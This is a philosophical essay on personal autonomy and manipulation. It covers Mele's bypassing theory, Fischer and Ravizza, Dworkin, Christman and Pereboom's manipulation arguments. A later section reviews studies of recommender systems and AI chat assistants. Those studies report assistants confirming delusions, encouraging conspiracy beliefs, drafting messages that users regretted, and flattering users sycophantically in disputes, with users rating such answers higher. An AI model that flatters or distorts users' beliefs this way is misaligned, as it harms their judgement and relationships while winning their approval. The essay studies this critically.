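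Mele and the other main bypassing theorists reject the simple rule that an act is unfree whenever it comes from an attitude that the person acquired by bypassing and neither arranged nor consented to, though some critics have read Mele as accepting it. They are right to reject it, because many things affect our attitudes every day without passing through our judgement and without making our acts unfree. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) retells Mele's case of Carl, who has committed himself to eating no snacks for six months. He has a few medium-strength urges a day, can always resist them, and occasionally doesn't. A manipulator then gives him about one extra urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and Carl gives in to it one time in twenty. Hardly anyone would think that he is responsible for the snacks he eats on the ordinary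 urges but not for the ones he eats on the extra urges.

So the size of the change matters, but there is no agreed way to measure it. De Marco lists some possible measures: how many attitudes changed and by how much, how central they are to the person, whether they include attitudes about attitudes, and how hard they are to resist or modify. Piet's change is small by most of these measures, since he acquired a single, peripheral taste, but large by one, since he would now choose an afternoon at the hives over nearly anything else.

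Other theorists also ask whether the person had an opportunity to assess the new attitude. On McKenna's historical theory, as De Marco presents it, a bypassed attitude removes freedom only if the person can neither shed nor weaken it by the time she acts, and only if she lacked the opportunity to assess it with abilities she already had. Fischer holds that a person must have had a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through her character and practical reasoning. These conditions make it harder to use a historical account against the platform. Piet had four months, sound faculties and all his old values, and on any evening he could have asked himself why he was watching so much about bees. His opportunity may not have been fair, since he did not know that the system was feeding a taste he had never asked for. But De Marco notes that a satisfying account would need to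 explain more fully what makes an opportunity reasonable and fair.

Bypassing can happen without a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house and changed her in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. A bypassing theorist can excuse Natalie for the same reason as Sally, whereas Frankfurt would hold both women responsible.

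Natalie's case is a problem for bypassing theorists because ordinary events can change people in similar ways. Cyr quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who points out that many people undergo changes as uninvited and irrational as Beth's. Some begin to value parenthood the moment an unwanted child is born. Self-declared party animals become industrious workers and put it down to age. People find religion, or lose it, after extreme loneliness and pain. We don't usually think that these people have stopped being responsible for what they do. If a storm takes away Natalie's freedom, bypassing theorists need to explain why childbirth doesn't take away a parent's.

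A bypassing theorist can answer that most such changes are less radical than they look. New parents keep most of their old values and can use them to make sense of the new one. However, some conversions are total and owe nothing to the convert's own assessment. In those cases the theorist must say, to be consistent, that the new values are not, or not yet, the convert's own. This conclusion has some intuitive support, since the old friends of a sudden convert often say much the same thing.

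### Must there be a past at all?

Mele's condition is a negative historical condition, which means it rules out a certain kind of past, namely one like Sally's. A positive historical condition requires the agent to have a certain kind of past. As Mele uses the terms, every positive condition implies that nobody could be responsible for the first thing she ever does, because she would have no past as an agent when she did it. He stops at a negative condition because he can think of beings who might be responsible for their first action.

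Athena is an instant agent like McKenna's Suzie Instant, except that she is robustly able to shed any of her pro-attitudes (attitudes in favour of something). Mele argued in 1995 that, other things being equal, nothing prevents Athena from possessing these attitudes autonomously. She satisfies any negative condition because she has no past, and therefore no bad past. If she is possible, she is a counterexample to every positive condition.

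Mele does not claim that she is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of mental content, what a thought is about depends on the thinker's causal history, so a being that sprang from nowhere would have no thoughts and could not act.

Minutelings avoid this problem. Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years and exercise their muscles daily. They copy the complete psychological profile of an actual person, including apparent memories, and merge it with one of the bodies. The result is a conscious being that can live for no more than a minute. Its attitudes derive from those of a real person, so they have content even on Davidson's view. Mele imagines a minuteling and a normal adult with the same profile, each facing the same morally significant decision at that moment. He is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible for what it decides. He thinks the minuteling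 and the original person are two people, but someone might argue that they are one person in two places, in which case the minuteling's first action took place long ago and it is no exception.

If neither example works, a positive condition might be true, but Mele doubts that we would have learned much about responsibility. We might only have learned something about what it takes to be an agent, or about personal identity. One could make his negative condition positive by adding that the person must have acted at least once before, but he thinks we would learn very little from this addition.

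McKenna has suggested a minimal positive condition of roughly this kind, on which a responsible person must have a history free of anything that defeats responsibility, such as severe manipulation. For anyone with a past, this seems no different from a negative condition that excludes the same events. The two conditions give different results for beings like Athena, who have no past and so meet the negative condition but fail McKenna's. To prefer his version, we would need a reason to think that a past in which nothing relevant went wrong contributes something that having no past does not.

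More demanding positive conditions would change our verdicts on real people. Suppose that an attitude is someone's own only if she has assessed it. Ruth's love of bees passes and Piet's fails, but most people's tastes in food and love for their parents fail too. Under a negative condition, all of these attitudes count as the person's own unless someone finds a fault in how they came about. A defender of Piet would prefer a negative condition, because anyone who denied that his love of bees was his own would then have to say what is wrong with four months of bee clips.

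### Taking responsibility for one's own mechanism

The best-known positive condition comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in a 1998 book. They focus on the mechanism, or process, that produces an act, such as ordinary practical reasoning. The mechanism must respond to reasons in a sane pattern. The supplement on compatibilism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something is wrong with how she handles reasons.

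The mechanism must also be the agent's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. She must also have based these beliefs, in an appropriate way, on her evidence. This last condition brings in her history, because for most of us the evidence is what happened when we acted. A child who breaks things and notices how others react gradually comes to see herself in this way.

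This condition gives the expected verdict that Beth is not responsible. Cyr explains that, for Fischer and Ravizza, a brainwashed person acts from a manipulation mechanism, which is distinct from the ordinary practical reasoning for which she had presumably taken responsibility. She also lacks the right sort of evidence for seeing herself as responsible when she acts from it. Piet, by contrast, still decides what to do with his afternoons by ordinary practical reasoning, and a new taste among his reasons hardly amounts to a new mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore hold him responsible for spending the school-trip money, but their condition does not settle whether the taste is his own.

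Mele objects to Fischer and Ravizza's demand about evidence with the example of Phil, who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for gratitude or resentment. Phil still gives time and money to good causes. One night brain surgeons implant the opposite belief in him, without drawing on any of his experiences as an agent. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Fischer and Ravizza's condition implies that he is not responsible for this good deed, because he acquired the right view of himself in the wrong way. Mele expects few readers to feel any pull towards that verdict.

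Phil is a less damaging counterexample than he seems. His kindness was already his own, and the surgeons changed only his beliefs about deserving credit for it. That may be why we are happy to give him credit. If they had implanted the kindness too, his case would be like that of the reformed Chuck, and many of us would hesitate. But this reply relies on the history of Phil's values, so it doesn't answer Mele's point about the history of his self-image.

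The same question arises for an instant agent who sees herself as responsible from her first moment. In a 2021 article, Fischer is willing to concede for the sake of argument that such agents are possible. Mele thinks Fischer and Ravizza then need to explain why her view of herself is adequate only if she acquired it partly through the consequences of past acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement raises two further difficulties. If responsibility depends on seeing oneself as responsible, a person might escape it by never taking that view, although we often blame people precisely for refusing to see themselves as the source of a harm. Manipulators with enough time could also arrange the process by which someone takes responsibility for her mechanism. A hypnotist can produce a counterexample to structural accounts in one night by installing endorsement along with desire. A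 counterexample to a historical account might take him years, but he could still produce one. A designer who starts before the victim's birth, as a goddess does in a case from the free will debate, need not bypass any of the victim's capacities.

### Hypnosis, chosen change and schooling

Hypnosis is an easy case for a historical account. A bypassing theorist can object both to the desire the hypnotist installs and to the endorsement of it that he adds. Installing more attitudes doesn't answer the objection, because each one is another case of bypassing.

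It is harder to say how the victim could ever make the new attitudes his own. De Marco distinguishes his situation from Judith's, in a case based on one of Fischer and Ravizza's. Manipulators implant in Judith a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane and change nothing else, so she can judge the desire by all her old attitudes. De Marco suggests that she can act on it freely if she considers it and doesn't want to change it significantly. If she wants to be rid of it, she doesn't act on it freely until she has had the opportunity to alter it or learn to resist it reliably. The hypnotist's thoroughly manipulated victim can't judge an implanted desire this way, because he would be judging it by other implanted attitudes. De Marco calls such cases hard and says that no bypassing theorist has a fully developed answer to them.

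Mele has offered a partial account of how implanted values can become a person's own, which De Marco adapts to a story of two fathers. Pat was a mediocre father who became a devoted one through years of effort. Paul was a selfish father until scientists implanted Pat's values in him overnight, and the next day he takes out a large loan for his daughter's first year at college. That decision does not seem free. But Paul had always valued his own happiness above everything, and the scientists did not change that. Over the following year he learns that nothing makes him as happy as his children do. He can then embrace his new values because of an old one. His approval counts for something because the scientists did not also implant the standard by which he judges the new values.

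When a person chooses to be changed, her consent can make the resulting attitude her own even though the method bypasses her capacities. De Marco's article is about treatments that alter offenders' brains to prevent reoffending, which a state might impose without consent. One offender might receive such a treatment by force, while another talks it over, wants it and validly consents. The two may change equally and become equally unlikely to offend, but bypassing theorists have grounds to call only the first man's later acts unfree.

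Suppose that in January Piet had been tired of having no hobby, and had asked the platform to show him bee clips until he liked bees. He would have watched the same clips just as unthinkingly, but on a historical account the taste would be his own, because he had decided to acquire it. So a historical theorist who objects to what actually happened to Piet can't base the objection on exposure alone.

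Consent must also come at the right time. If the psychologists had asked Sally at noon whether she wanted to keep her new values, she would probably have said yes, since she saw nothing wrong with them. But that consent would have come from Chuck's values and would not have made them hers. Only consent given the night before could have helped, and she would never have given it.

Education is the most important of the three tests, because everyone has had some. A large change in a person's values need not threaten her freedom if it engages her capacities. De Marco imagines a new teaching method that rehabilitates offenders as thoroughly as any drug, but does so through their own powers of assessment. Bypassing theorists do not object to it. But children learn much of what they are taught before they can assess it. On Haji's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement describes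 it, a person's values are authentic if they arose in a way that helped her to evaluate them and left her free not to act on them. A child's sweetness is therefore not authentic if it was beaten into her.

Structural and historical theories can differ on how much a person's later approval of her upbringing counts. For example, two women of thirty might each be grateful for a strict childhood. A teacher made one of them practise the piano under protest, but at eighteen she was free to give it up, as many of his pupils did. The other's parents punished every sign of disagreement, and she now finds disagreement shameful. A structural theorist who finds both women equally wholehearted must treat their approval alike. A historical theorist can give the pianist's approval more weight because her schooling left her able to withhold it. This seems right, but it depends on her having some standard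 that her schooling did not supply, and a child whose schooling began before she valued anything may have no such standard.

Piet does have older values to go by. Suppose he considers the beekeeping in light of everything else he cares about, such as his daughter and his money, and decides to keep at it. If De Marco's suggestion is right, he could act freely on the taste from then on, even though it began with the clips.

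## Accounts that ask the person to judge her own history

If Piet does review his beekeeping, a friend might also tell him about the four months of clips, and he might laugh or never want to see a hive again. Some philosophers think that this reaction, or the one he would have if told, helps to settle whether the taste is his own. Like historical theorists, they think the past can make an attitude less a person's own. But they let the person judge her own past, while Mele and the other bypassing theorists rely on a general description of bad causes.

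The main defenders of this position are Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups them with Mele as "procedural" theorists and sets them apart from structural ones such as Frankfurt and Bratman. Still, they keep something of the structural view, because their accounts make autonomy depend partly on the person's own attitude, and Mele's condition does not.

### Dworkin's procedural independence

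Dworkin starts, as Frankfurt does, from the idea that a person governs herself when she identifies with what moves her. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, adds that the process of identifying must itself meet certain procedural constraints. Samantha Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature* (1999) sets out his account as two conditions:

1. Authenticity: the person identifies with her beliefs, desires and values after reflecting on them critically.
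2. Procedural independence: nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes the process of identifying alien to her.

Authenticity is mostly a structural condition. It requires the person to have reflected on the desire, wherever the desire came from. Procedural independence is historical, but it restricts only how the person came to endorse the desire. A woman could therefore get a desire from a hypnotist and still make it her own, if she later reflected on it and endorsed it without anyone tampering with her thinking. If the hypnotist installs the endorsement as well, she lacks procedural independence. Piet fails the authenticity condition because he has accepted his taste without ever reflecting on it. One evening of honest thought might be enough to meet it, as long as the clips had not shaped that thinking too.

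The weak point is the word "alien". An account of autonomy should tell us when something in a person's mind is alien to her, but Dworkin uses the same notion to say which influences on her endorsement are acceptable. Unless he can describe those influences independently, he has only said that the endorsement must be autonomous too. He later changed his view for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he dropped the explicit requirement of identification, partly in response to objections, and came to emphasise the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

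### Christman's test

Christman tries to say what a person's acceptance of an attitude has to survive. His first version, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), concerns her response to the way a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. In paraphrase, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
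2. Her lack of resistance did not (or would not) come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

All three conditions are historical, since they concern how the desire developed and how the person responded, or would have responded, as it developed. Christman's demand for rationality is modest. He asks for consistency, which for beliefs means only having no manifest contradictions. Mele notes that even this requirement applies only to the past reflection, though Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted the person to be minimally rational in the present too.

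This version handles Sally's case easily, because she would have fought the psychologists if she had been awake. The pianist's case is harder. She resisted the process that gave her a love of the piano, so this version seems to imply that the love is not her own, even though she later chose to go on playing.

Christman's later work avoids this result by asking about the person as she is now. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, and who has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The test concerns her attitude to the trait in light of its history, not her attitude to the history alone. For example, someone can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out.

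Christman gave the fullest statement in a 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its five conditions for being autonomous with respect to a basic value or commitment:

1. The person is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. We are to imagine her reflecting on it critically, at length and under a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that produced it.
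4. After such reflection she would not be alienated from the value. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection we are imagining.

The first two conditions are about her present abilities. The third requires her to think about her past, and the fourth connects that past with her sense of who she has been over time. The fifth is hard to apply without also looking at the past, although it seems to be about the present.

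By the definitions at the start, this is a historical account. Suppose that Ruth and Piet would both be disgusted to learn that a company had worked a taste into them, and that neither would mind having got one from a few long videos. Their minds are alike in the relevant respects, but the true story would alienate only Piet from his bees. If neither of them cared where tastes come from, their tastes would be equally their own. So the past makes a difference, but only as much as the person herself would give it. (Strictly, the 2009 conditions cover basic values and commitments, and a hobby may be too minor to count. The 1991 version covers any desire.)

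For Christman, an alienated person does more than lack enthusiasm for a trait. She feels it as a constraint, wants to reject it, and resists its effects. Someone who accepts her own inconsistencies with irony is not alienated, so Christman requires less than Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. Quante thinks he requires too little. Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. If only the deep kind counts, he says little about the many cases between wholehearted endorsement and outright revulsion. On hearing about the clips, Piet might well feel foolish, like the bees a little less, and still go out to them. Christman's definition implies that the taste is still Piet's, and gives us no way to say that it is less his than before.

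Quante also doubts that disowning a trait shows a lack of autonomy, since judging oneself harshly is an exercise of self-government. This seems right about the judgement, but Christman also requires that the person be able to alter the traits that repel her. Christman's unwilling addict understands himself perfectly well but is not autonomous, because he can't act on what he understands.

### Three people who learn how they changed

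A woman might join a strict church after a weekend retreat with a lot of singing and very little sleep. Years later, someone explains to her how tiredness and company make people suggestible. She agrees that she was exhausted, but thinks God couldn't have reached someone so stubborn any other way. She sees the retreat as a good part of her life story. On Christman's account, her faith is her own, provided that nothing distorts her reflection.

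A bypassing theorist would probably disagree. Christman argues against any theorist who condemns a process regardless of what the person thinks of it. In a footnote to the 1991 article, he writes that for any process, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For her, the process is an unusual way of governing herself.

The argument depends on the words "itself autonomous". The woman would give the sociologist the same answer whether she had always thought that people find the truth when their guard is down or came to think so at the retreat. If she had always thought so, she had a reason of her own to approve of the retreat. If she came to think so there, her approval has the same source as her faith and is much weaker evidence that the faith is hers.

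A person whose parents raised her to be deferential is harder to judge. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) discusses the usual example, which comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill. A wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and is proud to serve him. Knutzen reports that she counts as autonomous on Dworkin's view, but that other philosophers find her autonomy defective even though her subservience is voluntary.

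Hill's description of the wife, as Knutzen quotes it, doesn't include her childhood. Suppose that her parents taught her to defer, and that she hears an accurate account of this and is content. She may then meet the fourth condition, since Christman doesn't exclude any value because of its content. But she may fail an earlier one, because someone who forms few values of her own may not be able to examine the value she places on deferring. If she settles questions by deferring, she may ask her husband whether it is good to defer. She may also fail the last condition, because Christman counts an education as a distorting factor if it severely limits a person's opportunities to raise questions and reach fairly independent conclusions. So two equally contented wives can get different verdicts, like the two women who were grateful for their strict childhoods.

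Knutzen would instead ask whether such a person can recognise and respond to what really matters, which presumably includes her own interests. This gives a clear reason to worry about the wife, whoever raised her. But someone then has to say what really matters, and many philosophers fear that this would permit interference with people who have merely chosen unpopular lives. Knutzen argues that it need not, but Christman's account avoids the problem by leaving the judgment to the wife, which is probably its greatest attraction.

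The third person is a victim whose manipulators have also changed her standards of reflection. Christman raises this problem himself, in his 1991 footnotes, against a similar proposal by the philosopher Robert Young. Young held that a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire once she knows where it came from. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could control this reaction too. If we tell Sally at noon about the psychologists, for example, she may reply that they did her a favour, because she used to be soft. She knows the full history, reflects on it calmly and feels no alienation.

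Christman's fifth condition is meant for people like Sally. His examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent settled concentration and intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas. We could detect many of these by examining the person as she is now. But Sally can concentrate, and she can consider her old way of life, which she remembers. Christman describes a distorting factor more generally as one that guarantees a particular result. Sally's new values may well guarantee that she approves of them, but so do Chuck's, and Chuck made his own. If her reflection is distorted and his isn't, the difference must lie in how each of them acquired the standards they reflect with. The condition on reflection therefore has to be historical too, because a test of how someone reflects now can't detect that difference.

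This is awkward for Christman, because someone has to decide whether a person acquired her standards in an acceptable way. If she decides, she will use those same standards, or others that raise the same question. If we decide for her, using a rule about bypassing for example, then the rule settles the question instead of her own verdict. Quante makes a closely related criticism. If we base a person's imagined reflection on her actual psychology, she may feel no alienation where alienation would be appropriate. If we base it on general standards, it is no longer clear that the verdict is hers.

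Quante proposes replacing the list of conditions with a presumption that people are autonomous unless someone gives a sufficient reason to doubt it in a particular case. This works for Sally, since the psychologists' visit is an excellent reason to doubt her autonomy. It would also work for Piet, who could keep his bees without passing any test unless someone showed what was wrong with the clips. But the proposal doesn't tell us what would count as showing that, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Christman and the bypassing theorists.

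### Asking users which changes they accept

Researchers who study recommendation systems face a question close to Christman's. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis alone can't distinguish manipulation from welcome change, because some people want a system to change them. They propose that the system learn its users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences.

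Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds of preferences about preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, which is a preference about his future preferences. People also have preferences about what changes their preferences, and they generally welcome changes that come from gathering knowledge or experience for themselves. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation, by contrast, as a deliberate change by an outside party without the target's permission. They don't think it has to be hidden, so on their view Piet could have been manipulated even though he saw every clip.

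The practical suggestion is to ask for the user's consent. If a system understood how a recommendation would change her preferences, it could ask her first, much as film classification warns people about a film's content before they watch it. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred. A user who learns that the system has classified her as a lover of 1970s musicals could say that she doesn't recognise this taste, and the system could treat what she watched as an anomaly.

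Christman has the person judge after the change, with the history in front of her, whereas Ashton and Franklin would have her judge before it. Asking beforehand avoids the problem with asking Sally at noon, when she already has Chuck's values. But people turn down things they would have been grateful for, as the pianist would have done at seven. It is also unclear what the platform should have asked Piet. No single bee clip changed him noticeably, so asking him to consent to each one would have been pointless. He needed to hear about the whole series, and a system that only responds to pauses may not plan a series that anyone could describe to him.

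Ashton and Franklin recognize that their proposal is open to Christman's third case. They write that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. But a recommender that has to respect her meta-preferences could try to change those first and, if it succeeded, change her other preferences with her approval. They don't know how easy this would be and recommend finding out. Later technical work includes a formal endorsement constraint from 2026, which belongs with the causal-graph tests below. There is also now evidence on the more basic question of whether people approve of influences they would have reason to reject.

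### What users approve of

The largest body of data comes from chat assistants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. A Claude model rated this potential by checking, for example, whether the assistant had confirmed a delusion or given moral verdicts that the user kept asking for. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

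To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern changed in the few conversations with signs that distortion had actually happened. Approval was still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but far below average where they had apparently acted or made value judgements against their own values. To a large extent, these low ratings follow from how the researchers identified the cases. The signs they looked for in the last two categories often included expressions of regret, and people rarely give a thumbs-up to a conversation they regret. The ratings are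 therefore weak evidence that people disapprove once they see what has happened to them.

The conversation summaries are more useful here. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent lovers, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many soon regretted it. The summary gives "it wasn't me" as an illustration of what they wrote. These users disowned their words after seeing how they came about, which is close to what Christman means by alienation, although he is concerned with lasting traits. In a similar number of cases, users came to believe in conspiracies and other fantasies that the assistant had encouraged. Some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result, and most went on believing. Those who did had not seen that anything was wrong, so we can learn very little from their approval.

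Ratings like these are limited because people chose whether to give them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a different answer. A conversation with potential for distortion is also not necessarily harmful. Someone who asks for a script for a difficult phone call and gets a good one has reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues accept that their finding may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer.

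A randomised experiment can supply the missing comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its users too much. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. The community had blamed the writer in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of them.

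They then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read about an invented dispute and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past with an assistant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. In the live conversations, people with the sycophantic assistant were afterwards about one point more confident on a seven-point scale that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the invented disputes were larger. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, and were more inclined to use it again.

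People reported these intentions straight after a short conversation, so the experiments don't show how many apologies the answers prevented. They do show that the same answers can worsen people's judgement and raise their opinion of the adviser. The sycophantic assistant was also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. This may be part of the explanation, because a user can't easily mark an answer down for leaving out something she hasn't thought of.

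This matters because many companies train assistants partly with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that they had selected to invite distorting answers. They had a Claude model write 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were distorting about as often as the answers overall, even though the preference model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

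A thumbs-up is very different from the reflection Christman describes, because the user gives it immediately and usually without knowing how the answer affected her. Researchers could come closer to his test by telling people afterwards that the assistant had been set to agree with them, then asking them again a week later how right they had been. If they lost their extra confidence, that would suggest it had never been their own. If they kept it, the researchers would still have to find out whether the conversations had also changed what they count as being in the right.

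## Manipulation arguments from the free will debate

Someone whose standards changed along with her opinions can't easily tell by reflecting whether either is her own. Philosophers of free will make this problem as hard as they can by imagining a victim of manipulation who meets every condition compatibilists have proposed for free and responsible action.

Incompatibilists' manipulation arguments are especially awkward for historical theorists. Historical theorists say that Sally is not responsible for killing George because psychologists gave her the values she acted on, so they accept that outside causes can take away a person's responsibility. But if determinism is true, outside causes gave all of us our values. A historical theorist who is also a compatibilist therefore needs an objection to Sally's past that doesn't apply to everyone else's.

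### The argument and its two premises

McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, gives the general form. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Manipulation premise: if someone manipulates a person in manner X into doing something, she does not do it freely and is not morally responsible for it, even though she meets the compatibilist's conditions.
2. No-difference premise: she does not differ in any relevant respect from an ordinary person who meets the same conditions and whom earlier causes determine to do the same thing.
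3. Conclusion: the ordinary person does not act freely and is not morally responsible either.

An incompatibilist who makes a manipulation argument has to choose the kind of manipulation carefully. *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism* (Coates 2007) compares two cases. In one, a hypnotist makes a man cluck like a chicken. In the other, a gangster offers a desperate young man $2,500 to commit a murder, knowing that the sum will be enough. Both the hypnotist and the gangster are manipulating someone in an ordinary sense, but few people would deny that the young man murdered freely.

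A good manipulation case also has to leave the victim's capacities intact and still make us doubt that she is responsible. Compatibilists agree that a man drugged until he can't think straight is not responsible for what he does. But determinism doesn't stop anyone from thinking straight, so the no-difference premise is false in his case.

In 1963 the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who wires a man to a machine and presses buttons that make him will to raise his hand, to kick, or to fire a rifle at a passer-by. Taylor rightly called the man a puppet, but his case refutes only a crude compatibilism, which holds that a person is free whenever nothing stops him from doing what he wills.

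Robert Kane's 1996 example is closer to the subject of autonomy. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founders of a community condition its members from childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody coerces or punishes the members, and they are fully wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense. Kane thinks their wills are not their own, because other people created their purposes.

### Four versions of Professor Plum

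The most discussed manipulation argument comes from Derk Pereboom, who has revised it several times since 1995. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons while meeting four compatibilist conditions. First, the killing is in character and no irresistible desire drives him. Second, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt requires. Third, his reasoning responds to reasons in the sane pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Fourth, he has the general ability to grasp moral reasons and control his behaviour by them, as R. Jay Wallace requires.

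1. The button: neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Otherwise he would not have done it.
2. The program: neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to reason in a way that is often, though not always, egoistic, and in his present circumstances this determines him to kill White.
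3. The training: Plum is an ordinary human being. His family and community trained him rigorously to be just as egoistic, when he was too young to prevent or change it.
4. The ordinary life: Plum grew up in normal circumstances, in a world where determinism is true, and is just as egoistic as before.

The second case moves the intervention from the moment before Plum's decision, when the button is pressed, to his creation, when he is programmed. The third makes the causes familiar by replacing the neuroscientists with parents and neighbours who train him. The fourth removes the special training and leaves an ordinary life in a deterministic world. Pereboom claims that none of these changes could explain, in a principled way, why Plum would be responsible after the change but not before it. So if Plum isn't responsible in the button case, he isn't responsible in the ordinary one either. Pereboom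 thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

A compatibilist may naturally suspect that the small differences between Pereboom's cases add up, but must then say what accumulates. It can't be Plum's present capacities, which Pereboom holds constant. The best candidate is Plum's history. In the button case, he acquired his strong egoism a moment ago, whereas the ordinary Plum has had it since he was young, with years to act on it and perhaps regret it. But the programmed Plum has lived with his egoism too, so if this difference is the relevant one, the compatibilist should draw the line between the button case and the program case.

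### Ernie and the goddess

Mele's 2006 zygote argument is about someone much like the programmed Plum. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and present state. So she creates a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will develop into a man, Ernie, whose action thirty years later will bring about the event. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way.

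The argument is that Ernie isn't free or responsible because of how his zygote came to exist in a deterministic universe, and since Bernie doesn't differ from him in any relevant way, Bernie isn't responsible either. Mele himself doesn't endorse it. McKenna reports that Mele is not inclined to say that Ernie acts freely, but isn't convinced that Ernie doesn't.

Ernie is the hard case for historical accounts because nothing they object to has happened to him. He had no earlier values for Diana to overwrite, and she did all her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Apart from Diana's role, his life is like anyone else's. We can suppose he worked as hard on his character as Sally did on hers. He doesn't meet Mele's condition for people like Sally, and he can take responsibility for his practical reasoning in the normal way. As De Marco and Cyr point out, bypassing theorists can't find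 a difference between Ernie and a standard person in a determined world.

McKenna isn't sure that the distinction between designing a person and manipulating one matters much, because designing someone to act later seems to be manipulation that starts before he exists. He may be right about Diana's conduct, but the timing matters for Ernie, because before he existed he had no values for her to override. Historical theorists can therefore consistently say that Sally lost something and Ernie didn't. But they can't say that Ernie's values are not his own unless they are willing to say the same of Bernie's.

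### Accepting that the victim may be responsible

Hard-liners, such as Frankfurt, reject the manipulation premise. McKenna defends a more cautious version of this reply, claiming only that the victim may be responsible. Soft-liners agree that the victim isn't responsible but reject the no-difference premise, and look for a relevant difference between the victim and an ordinary determined person.

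The soft line sounds more attractive because it lets us keep our reactions to Sally and Plum, but McKenna advises compatibilists to lean towards the hard line. If a soft-liner finds that the victim lacks some condition, the incompatibilist can usually rewrite the story so that the manipulators supply it. Pereboom has already revised Plum's story in this way. In his 2001 version, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment, and several critics objected that this bypassed his agency altogether. In later versions the neuroscientists press one button. The soft-liner could block such revisions only if it were impossible in principle to reproduce the causes of a free act artificially, and McKenna sees no reason to think it is. He thinks that a compatibilist who meets a nearly adequate case should add what is missing herself and then take the hard line.

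His warning applies best to conditions on the victim's present state, because a manipulator can always make the victim meet them. It has less force against a negative historical condition. If a bypassing theorist objects that somebody overwrote Sally's values, the incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that nobody did, but the victim then resembles Ernie rather than Sally. The bypassing theorist eventually has to take a hard line, but only about Ernie, where that is much easier to defend.

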